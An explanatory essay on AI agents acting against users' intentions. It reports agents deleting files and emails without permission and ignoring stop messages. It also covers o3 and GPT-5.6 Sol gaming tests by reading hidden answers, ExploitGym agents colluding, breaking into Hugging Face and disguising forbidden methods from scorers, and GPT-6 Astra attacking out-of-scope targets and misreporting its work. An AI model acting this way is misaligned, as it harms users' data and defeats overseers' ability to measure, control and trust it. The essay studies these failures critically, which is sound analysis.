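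Harnad could fairly reply that none of these machines meets his standard, since they can do only a small part of what people do with the things they talk about. They therefore can't show what a robot with full human abilities would understand. But his standard combines understanding a request with the physical skill to carry it out, and the robots' results let us assess the two separately. Apollo 2's trouble with light bulbs shows a lack of manual skill, but it is little evidence about whether the robot understood the request, since an electrician with a broken wrist would understand it and have the same trouble.

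## Two agents that deleted data: losing track of the files and of the instruction

Like SayCan's robot, a software agent works from a written record of the job, and that record can be wrong or incomplete. In July 2025 an agent lost a user's files because it was mistaken about a folder. In February 2026 another agent began clearing a user's inbox without permission. She said her instruction to wait was no longer in the agent's record.

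### Moving files to a folder that wasn't there

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a new Google agent that runs operating system commands. He ran it in a test folder on a Windows computer and asked it to rename that folder and move the contents into another folder, "anuraag_xyz project".

| What the agent did | What it concluded | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Considered renaming the folder it was working in | It couldn't, so it needed another approach | Correct |
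| Ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, to create a folder one level up | The new folder existed there | Nobody could find it there afterwards |
| Ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, then moved the subfolders separately | Everything was in the new folder | Everything had left the old folder |
| Listed the old folder and found it empty | The move had worked | The files weren't where Gupta had asked for them |
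| Tried to undo the move and couldn't find the new folder | The files were lost for good | Gupta apparently found them later |

Gupta at first agreed that the files were gone. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) relays his explanation. The `mkdir` command failed, and the agent didn't detect the failure. When a file is moved to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows gives the file the folder's name instead. Each file was therefore renamed "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still records the loss this way.

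That explanation is probably wrong. Gupta had written it with the help of AI, and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, Windows users objected that `move` can't put several files under one name. Overwriting would also have left a single file called "anuraag_xyz project", and the agent's output showed no such file. The last comment quotes a later message from Gupta saying he found the files in the top-level folder of his C: drive. This is second-hand, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* describes his original post as deleted. But the later message explains why there was no "anuraag_xyz project" file better than overwriting does.

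How the files got there is unclear. One commenter guessed that `mkdir` worked but created the folder in the wrong place. The two dots in the command mean "one level up". If Gemini CLI reached the test folder through a link stored elsewhere on the disk, one level up from the link would not be the place Gupta had in mind. Whether the command failed or created the folder in the wrong place, the agent was wrong about the folders on the disk from that point on, and every later step relied on that mistake.

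The agent knew what moving files involves, since it chose sensible commands and put them in a sensible order. It was wrong about one folder, much as the taxi network trained on random walks had a good map but lost track of the taxi. Fortune (2026) describes a more damaging error of this kind. A setup mistake on a new laptop left a coding agent wrong about which systems were real and which were duplicates, so it erased a live system belonging to a developer named Grigorev. He recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

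### Checks that can't fail

WinBuzzer reports that Gupta blamed the lack of a "read-after-write" check, in which a program looks at the result of each change before it continues. However, the agent did check something. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that it listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete. The old folder would have been empty wherever the files had gone:

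P(old folder empty | files in the new folder) = P(old folder empty | files somewhere else) = 1

An observation that is equally likely in both cases can't distinguish between them. The agent needed to list the destination before it moved anything.

A safer form of the command would have done part of this automatically. One commenter showed that if the destination ends in a backslash, Windows accepts only an existing folder and otherwise reports an error. That would have prevented the accident if the folder didn't exist, but not if it existed in the wrong place.

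An agent can also run a check that doesn't test the result. In the frontpage discussion, a user describes an agent that couldn't get a program to build properly. It ran a command that printed "Built successfully", then took that message as confirmation. Another user says his agent often misses the output of its own tests and keeps "fixing" code that has already passed. In that case the fault may lie in the program that runs commands for the model, which might cut off their output or fail to report errors, and a more capable model wouldn't solve that problem.

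The agent must also be able to look in the right place. Gemini CLI told Gupta that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that was true, the agent could move files to folders it couldn't inspect. Its designers could have avoided this by blocking such moves or by letting the agent list any folder it can write to.

Checking works best when the user can still reverse the action. A third user in the discussion had told Claude to save a version of the project after every command. Claude deleted a whole source file when it meant to remove one unused function, noticed the mistake and restored the file. The user thought Claude had used the wrong command to restore it, but the saved version was so recent that this hardly mattered. Vanlightly recommends similar protections borrowed from databases, such as a log of each operation and backups that the agent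 can read but not change. He doubts that the agent should do the recovery itself, because the false picture that caused the damage may also spoil the repair.

A user whose agent announces that everything is gone should stop the agent and look for the data by other means, because the agent may be wrong. Gupta's agent told him "I have lost your data", which was apparently false. A few days earlier, a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of a user called Jason Lemkin and told him that it couldn't be rolled back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

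### An instruction that worked on a small inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it. She asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

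Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that her instruction was lost in the process. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the program running the agent compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary, usually written by a language model. The agent then continues from the summary and the most recent messages.

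Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 40 emails needs only 20,000 tokens, so the agent can read the user's instruction throughout. In a real inbox, the agent reaches the limit after about 400 emails. By then, the instruction is among the oldest text in the conversation, so it is among the first to be summarised. A summary might read "The user wants old mail cleared out; the messages to keep are listed below." That could be accurate, but the agent would have lost the condition that it must wait.

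A condition like this is easy to leave out of a summary, which has to cover the messages the agent has sorted and the work that remains, because an instruction not to delete anything has produced no results to report. Long jobs make the problem worse, since a later summary can't restore what an earlier one dropped. If each summary keeps the condition with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that it survives *n* summaries is *s*ⁿ. With *s* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, the chance is about 67%.

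If Yue is right, the agent didn't misunderstand her. It had followed the same kind of instruction on the toy inbox, and stopped following it when the instruction was no longer in the text it was processing. Her test couldn't have revealed the problem, because the toy inbox never filled the space available for that text. A tester could look for it by giving the same instruction with inboxes of 50, 500 and 5,000 messages and counting how often the agent deletes something without permission. We can't get that rate from publicised incidents, because people seldom post about an inbox that an agent tidied correctly.

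### What the lost sentence doesn't explain

The explanation relies on Yue's account. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public record contains no session logs, no full prompt and no analysis by OpenClaw's developers. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Yue wrote that she watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. The commands in her screenshots refer to trashing messages, which Gmail normally lets users recover for 30 days.

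One of those commands was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's "keep list". So the agent seems to have kept the results of its sorting, as we would expect if Yue's explanation is right. But the model could also have issued this command if her instruction was still available to it and it disregarded the instruction, as models sometimes do.

Another instruction could also have overridden hers. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone on X suggested this, because OpenClaw's settings can include instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one. CoClaw says instead that she had encouraged the agent to be proactive, which conflicts with her reply. Both causes could have contributed, since agents typically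 reload their settings files and a leftover line about being proactive could have survived the compaction that removed her request to wait.

Compaction is also a poor explanation for what the agent did next. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. These messages were short and recent, so they should have been the last to be lost in a summary.

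Perhaps OpenClaw held her messages until the agent finished its current run, so the model didn't see them in time. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documentation lists plain phrases, such as "stop", that interrupt the agent. If the program looks for an exact match, "Stop don't do anything" might not count. Either would be an ordinary software fault. It would be more worrying if the model received the messages and carried on, because then keeping the original instruction in view might not have helped either. Whatever the cause, a stop button should end the process directly instead of sending the model another message to interpret.

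### Keeping the condition in force

Storing instructions outside the conversation is one way to avoid losing them. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions, which the program can add back to the model's input after each summary. Yue could have put "never delete mail without my approval" in such a file, but she would have had to realise beforehand that this sentence needed protection and the rest of her request didn't. The engineer who tells an agent to delete old backups but "keep the last month" has the same problem, because she may think of both instructions as one job.

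Standing instructions also stay in effect when they shouldn't, as a forgotten "be proactive" would. And a model can fail to follow an instruction even when it is in the model's context. One user in the frontpage discussion has Claude add a lesson to its instruction file whenever it makes a mistake. He reports mixed results and says the agent becomes less predictable as the file grows.

A stronger remedy is to require approval in the software itself. The model can request a deletion, but the program won't carry it out until a person agrees, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model remembering anything. OpenClaw's documentation describes action plans that wait for approval, according to CoClaw, though it isn't known whether Yue was using them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for how often it must check with the user. According to Fortune, Grigorev later wrote that by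 letting his agent both make and execute the changes, he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Approval rules have to cover every way of causing the damage. One user in the Hacker News discussion blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on Linux and Mac computers. That rule wouldn't have stopped Gupta's agent, which used `move`. It also wouldn't stop `git reset --hard`, which can discard a programmer's unsaved work. Another user's agent ran that command when he asked it to correct a mistake.

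People also get tired of approving commands. One programmer says he reviews every command from two or three agents at once and still works ten times as fast as before. Another replies that nobody has time for that. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands in a row may well approve a harmful one out of habit.

A confirmation prompt helps an attentive user only if they can see the error in what they are approving. Yue would have refused a prompt on her phone to trash everything older than 15 February. Gupta would probably have approved `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, because it looked like what he had asked for and neither he nor the agent knew where the files would end up. Protecting his files required a check on the destination folder, which wouldn't have helped Yue.

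For a job like Yue's, the simplest protection is to give the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it. The agent can still list suggestions, and if it loses the instruction to wait, the emails stay in the inbox. Yue would have had to delete them herself or grant the agent permission to do so after reading the list.

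## The wish to save a mother from a burning building: literal and intended meaning

Summer Yue typed the condition that her agent apparently lost, but people leave most of their conditions out of an instruction, usually because they never think of them. An engineer who types "delete the old backups" won't add that the agent mustn't save storage by closing the company's account. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a story about a rescue to show how many such conditions there are. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and his story has become a standard example in arguments about whether machines will do what people mean.

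### The Outcome Pump

A man in a wheelchair sees that his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He can't go in, but he owns a device called an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user gives each possible outcome a reset probability. When an outcome occurs, the device sends time back to the start with that probability, and events run again, perhaps differently. If an outcome *x* would ordinarily happen with probability *P*(*x*) and has a reset probability of *r*(*x*), its chance with the device switched on is

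*P*\*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)(1 − *r*(*x*)) / Σ *P*(*y*)(1 − *r*(*y*))

where the sum covers all possible outcomes *y*. For example, if the user tosses a coin and sets the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The device doesn't accept English. The son holds up a photo of his mother, uses the device's pattern matching to select her body, and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. He shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and presses Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from where the centre used to be. The device has a regret button but makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely, and a burning beam falls on the son before he can reach it.

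The son could have added conditions to his wish. The later rows of this table give similar conditions, based on Yudkowsky's list of other things the son values.

| What the son specifies | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| She gets as far as possible from the building's centre | The gas main explodes and throws her clear |
| The same, but the building mustn't explode | She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck |
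| She ends up outside the building's boundaries | The walls crumble, so there are no boundaries, or a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire |
| She also survives | She has terrible burns |
| She is also unhurt | A giant purple monster seizes her and leaves her traumatised |
| She is also calm | A wormhole drops her on a desert island, away from everyone she knows |

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The son rejects the explosion because he foresees that it would kill his mother, not because he has a stored rule against blowing up buildings with her inside. To cover every case in advance, he would have to write down his judgment of every possible course of events. A firefighter doesn't need such a list, because she shares most of those judgments and would never consider an explosion.

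However, the device is likely to cause an explosion only if its settings favour that outcome very strongly. Suppose one such fire in ten ends with a firefighter carrying the person 50 metres away, and one in a million ends with a blast that throws them 100 metres. Without the device, the rescue is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the device lets the 100-metre outcome stand twice as often as the 50-metre one, the rescue is still 50,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the settings favour it by a factor of more than 100,000.

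This matters for language models because they start from something like the ordinary frequencies of what people write, and most written plans for getting people out of fires involve ladders and firefighters. Training that rewards results pushes a model away from what people usually write, and the harder it pushes, the more the exact definition of a good result matters.

### Would a clever machine make such a mistake?

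Richard Loosemore attacked stories of this kind in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, including one about the "Maverick Nanny", an AI meant to make people happy that decides to connect everyone's brain to a dopamine drip. In an online comment, he objected that the story requires a machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity but unable to see that people who beg it to stop aren't happy with its plan. He argued that if a machine fails so badly at one subtle problem, we have no reason to expect it to solve all the others, such as how to prevent people from unplugging it.

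He is right that such a gap in a machine's understanding would need explaining. But the Outcome Pump didn't misunderstand anything, because it had no understanding of English or of mothers. It did exactly what its settings specified. The question is whether a machine that understood the son would act on what it understood.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, took this up in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines someone who, after a wish ends in disaster, concludes that the genie must have been too stupid, too weak or full of hatred. Bensinger suggests instead that the genie understood the wish perfectly well but was not built to act on what the speaker meant.

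The obvious remedy is to tell the machine to work out what we mean and then do that. Bensinger's main objection concerns the order of events:

1. Programmers have to give the machine a goal before it becomes highly intelligent.
2. At that stage it can't understand a sentence such as "be friendly", so they must express the goal in code.
3. They don't fully understand their own values, so the code will contain mistakes.
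4. The machine later becomes intelligent enough to recognise the mistakes, but it evaluates any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
5. So it has no reason to correct them.

The second step has held up least well. Language models could follow English sentences well before anyone thought they were superintelligent. Developers also use this ability in training. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model judges possible answers against written principles, and the developers train a model on those judgments. The fourth step doesn't depend on how programmers specify the goal, so it would still apply to a system that had learned the wrong goal.

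Readers disagree about what Bensinger meant by a genie that doesn't care. On one reading, the machine would "know what you want, and yet disobey the instructions". The researcher Matthew Barnett defends another reading, that "the AI will care too much about the utility function you gave it". (A utility function is a formula that scores each outcome.) Another reader replied that if Barnett is right, the title is misleading and the argument covers only machines whose goals somebody wrote by hand.

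The two readings are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The son entered a formula and shouted a sentence. A machine that follows the formula exactly will disregard the sentence wherever the two conflict, even if it understands both. Nobody writes such a formula for a language model, which learns in training to respond to sentences. But training can produce a goal that matches the intended one only by coincidence, as happened in CoinRun.

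### Barnett on GPT-4

In 2023 Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic. Critics often take him to be saying that MIRI expected AI to be bad at understanding human values, but he explicitly rejects that claim. His argument is about how to specify those values. We can picture a system that chooses whichever action *a* has the highest expected score:

chosen action = the *a* that maximises E[*U*(outcome) | *a*]

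The builders of an AI system have to find a function *U* that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and make the system choose its actions by *U*. Barnett points out that Nate Soares of MIRI presented both tasks as important in a 2017 talk. Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room as an example. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

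Barnett distinguished understanding values from specifying them because a system could understand what people want and then lie about it or say nothing. A specification has to be something that people can consult. He argued that GPT-4 came close to this. It could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, in writing that anyone could check, and it usually did what its users intended even when they worded a request badly. He concluded that specifying values was easier than MIRI had suggested. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had worked out how to make an AI care about them.

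He has a good case about everyday outcomes. A current model asked to rank the outcomes in the table would almost certainly put a safe rescue by a firefighter above all of them, without needing a list of conditions. In 2007 nobody knew how to write a program that could do this.

### What Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought that getting something into a system's predictions is fairly straightforward, but getting it into the system's preferences is much harder, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes this second problem harder still. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be used in the machine if anyone could build one but don't solve the main problem. In a preface added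 to the essay in 2024, he also pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

Bensinger agreed that a score people can consult is different from understanding alone, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a tool an important part of the problem. Another participant joked that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short specification of human values. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger would be slow and would know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and evaluate each step as it happens. That is an advantage, but the system could still ignore the model's evaluation, just as it could ignore the stranger's answer.

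Soares disagreed more fundamentally about which part is difficult. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, he repeats his view that most of the problem is directing a powerful system at any chosen target, rather than choosing the target. He adds that he doesn't assume every practical AI will be neatly organised around a single objective. In his exchange with Barnett, he said we learn little from the fact that GPT-4 knows to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thinks the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good targets when a superintelligence optimises for them. He thinks ordinary people can't do this directly either.

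### Two meanings of "human values"

The two sides partly meant different things by "human values". Barnett mostly meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in a given situation, which GPT-4 can report fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares often meant what people would conclude if they knew more and had thought for much longer, an ideal that Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. No model can simply find those conclusions in existing text, because nobody has done the thinking yet. One commenter who pointed out the difference also doubted that the second definition is coherent.

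Barnett replied that a system with a limited task needs only part of this. To cure cancer without killing the patients, it needs to know which side effects people would object to, but it doesn't need most of moral philosophy. Similarly, the engineer's agent needs to know which backups she would be upset to lose, and she could tell it that herself.

But even on the first definition, a score that is good enough for ordinary use may be a poor target for an extreme search. Suppose a model wrongly gives a top score to one harmful plan in 10,000. If a person thinks of five plans and asks the model to check them, the chance that they include such a plan is about 0.05%. A program that searches a million plans will find about 100 of them, and since they all have top scores, it may well choose one. Barnett acknowledged this kind of problem and said that people would need better ways to supervise very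 capable systems.

### Does it help that the concepts came first?

Bensinger assumed that an AI would be given its goal before it understood what people mean. With language models, this order is partly reversed. A model learns from text what people mean by "harm" and "consent" before post-training turns it into an agent, so developers can try to direct it at concepts it already has. Some participants in the Barnett debate regarded this as a real change in the problem.

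One reply is that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to learn, including the wrong ones. Suppose training tends to find the simplest goal that earns high rewards, so that

*P*(goal) ∝ 2^(−*K*)

where *K* is the number of bits of information it takes to pick out the goal, given what the model already knows. To use invented numbers, let "do what the user wants" take 30 bits and "do what earns approval" take 25. The second is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. If the model learns more about people and the figures fall to 10 and 5, the second is still 32 times as likely. So early human-like concepts help only if they make the intended goal simpler relative to its rivals, or if developers use them to create training tasks on which the rivals fail.

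A model's concepts and motives might also be good enough without closely matching ours. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith observes that image classifiers seem to sort pictures in a somewhat inhuman way, since slight alterations that wouldn't fool a person can fool them. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Carlsmith thinks AIs with alien motivations might be similar. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human system from seeking power over people.

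The comparison with classifiers is stronger when nobody is searching for their mistakes. A classifier that mislabels one odd photo in 10,000 may still be useful, but an agent that searches for the plan with the highest score is more like someone looking for that photo.

### When to ask

An agent that can judge outcomes well may still be unsure which one the speaker wants. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the speaker. If the speaker's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

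*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the engineer still needs some of the old backups for an audit. Losing them would then cost the company $50,000, while a question would take $10 of her time. The expected loss from deleting them is $1,000, so the agent should ask first. If it can instead move the files to a folder from which she can restore them for $20, the expected loss is 40 cents, and it should go ahead without asking. An agent that makes its actions reversible can therefore interrupt people less often.

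A test of this ability has to penalise unnecessary questions, just as a test of robots has to penalise needless caution. It should also include pairs of tasks with the same wording but different backgrounds, because an agent that responds only to the wording will treat both tasks alike. In one version, for example, the folder might contain a note that the auditors want last year's copies.

Testers should also separate whether a model can identify a speaker's wishes from whether it acts on them. They could ask one copy of the model which files the engineer would want to keep, and give another copy the same folder with permission to delete. If both get it wrong, the model probably can't work out her intention. If the first copy answers correctly but the second deletes the files anyway, the model can work out her intention but fails to act on it. Such a test could help explain why GPT-5.6 goes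 beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5.

### Instructions from ants

The son and the engineer could both recognise a bad outcome if somebody described it to them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a speaker who couldn't. He imagines humans serving ants, as a way of thinking about an AI that is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He sets aside whether such an AI would want to obey, and supposes that each method of controlling it works. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and seven invented memoirs describe the results.

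| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only jobs within the ants' understanding, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, because the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time but act as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
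| Only give the ants information | They can point out food and predators but can't explain infection |
| Only take actions that the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
| What the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council with many rival theories sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

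In both the anteater farms and the exploding building, someone satisfies the specification in a terrible way. The son knew at once what had gone wrong, but the ants couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Asking the ants clarifying questions wouldn't help either, because they have no concept of a farm.

The council in the last memoir attempts something like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. Ants that could understand relativity would be very different creatures, and it isn't clear why their preferences should count as those of the actual ants. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be relying on its own view of what is good for them.

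One objection is that people, unlike ants, can learn. Conitzer replies that people would have to be able to learn to understand everything important that a superintelligence might do, and he sees no reason to be confident of that. He gives the example of quantum physics, which people still find very hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

That example may support the opposite conclusion. People who know no quantum physics make sensible decisions about lasers and medical scanners, because they can judge what the devices do for them. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing how the surgeon would perform it, if someone explains the risks in terms of pain, disability and death. So a speaker doesn't need to understand a plan to instruct a more capable listener, as long as the listener can honestly describe its consequences in terms the speaker already understands. Conitzer's problem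 remains for consequences that nobody could describe in such terms, but we can't give an example of one.

Conitzer thinks much of the current work on alignment may suit systems that are far faster than people or much better at engineering, but whose actions people can still understand. For a true superintelligence, he suggests the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that a good solution would require answers to all the problems of philosophy. One of these is whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and use them to fill in whatever our instructions leave out. Conitzer warns that we might not like the result, since the right thing to do could turn out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

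## Models that cheat and say so: knowing the intention and acting against it

A tester can ask a model what the user wants, give it a chance to act, and compare its answer with its actions. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, came close to this comparison in its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Several models had raised their test scores by tampering with the scoring. When METR asked one of them about it afterwards, the model said that this wasn't what the user wanted.

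### A fast program that did no work

In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to rewrite a program so that it ran faster and still gave correct results. The scoring software timed the new program and compared its output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3 wrote a program that found this stored answer and returned it without doing the calculation. The program also interfered with the timing, so the software recorded a fast result.

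METR found o3 cheating in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research engineering problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (under 1%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed the difference largely to o3 being able to see the code that calculated its score in the first set.

After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its approach followed the user's intentions, and it said no all ten times. On one task, telling o3 in advance to solve the problem in the intended way had little effect, and it still cheated in most runs.

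Unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, o3 could say what its developers wanted. That makes it look more like Bensinger's genie, which understands a wish but isn't built to act on it. However, ten answers are a small sample, and o3 is now several generations old.

### Eleven hours or 270

A year later, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

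The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, known as its 50% time horizon.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
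|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

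METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. The estimates also don't show what the model thought the rules were, because a run counts as cheating whether or not the model recognised it as cheating. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

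In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, on tens of thousands of agents. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

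Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agent was clearly told to use only that flaw, and that it would fail if it used any other approach. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. For those programs, the best an honest agent could do was report that the attack couldn't be done that way.

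OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking their targets. But they expected the scoring system to read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they then spent much of their effort making a forbidden solution look like a permitted one. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

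The agents were wrong to think OpenAI was running such a check, and they could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. But their mistake suggests that they understood the rule about the permitted flaw, because an agent that had misread it would have had no reason to disguise how it got its flag.

By hiding their methods, the agents showed only that they understood what would lose them marks. They may not have represented what the test's designers wanted, since the instructions gave the rule and the penalty together. A tester could separate the rule from the penalty by keeping the rule and truthfully telling some agents that nobody would check. If those agents stopped hiding their methods but still broke the rule, the threat of failing had been the reason for hiding them.

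The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and took no part.

The agents could also keep to restrictions. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and often followed them sensibly. But one agent with access to login details for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to try them because the other agents hadn't prohibited it. It looked to its peers for permission instead of to the people who had set the task.

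The agents may therefore have treated messages from their peers as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents. If that explains the attack, the agents gave too much weight to instructions from a source with no authority over them, rather than ignoring instructions in general.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise the important passages. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

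### Carrying on without asking

In late September OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

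According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued with a job without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. It had also become less likely to give up when a job got difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to balance persistence against staying within limits, and plans to investigate why the model got worse at staying within them.

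The two changes could have the same cause. When an agent lacks a password, it should sometimes look for another way to do the job and sometimes stop and ask. Training that rewards it for getting past obstacles will teach it to look for another way in both cases, unless some training tasks reward it for stopping.

These news reports don't give rates or describe individual tests, so they can't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra recognised the limits it crossed. There is better evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 Astra was based on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI tested it less.

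In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that were not listed as in scope, even though its instructions defined anything unlisted as outside the authorised environment. Eastern Eye also reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then went ahead, because it judged the action harmless or thought nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected its behaviour, but still regarded the actions as failures to follow instructions.

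### Why say one thing and do another?

Training may have rewarded the score instead of the intention behind it. Suppose a model gets one point for passing a training task and nothing for failing, and a monitor catches a share *d* of its cheating and deducts *f* points each time. If cheating works whenever the monitor misses it, the average reward for cheating is

(1 − *d*) − *d* × *f*

With *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 1, this comes to 0.2 points. An honest attempt at an impossible task scores zero, so training will favour cheating even though the monitor catches it 40% of the time. Developers could reverse this by awarding, say, 0.3 points for correctly reporting that the task is impossible.

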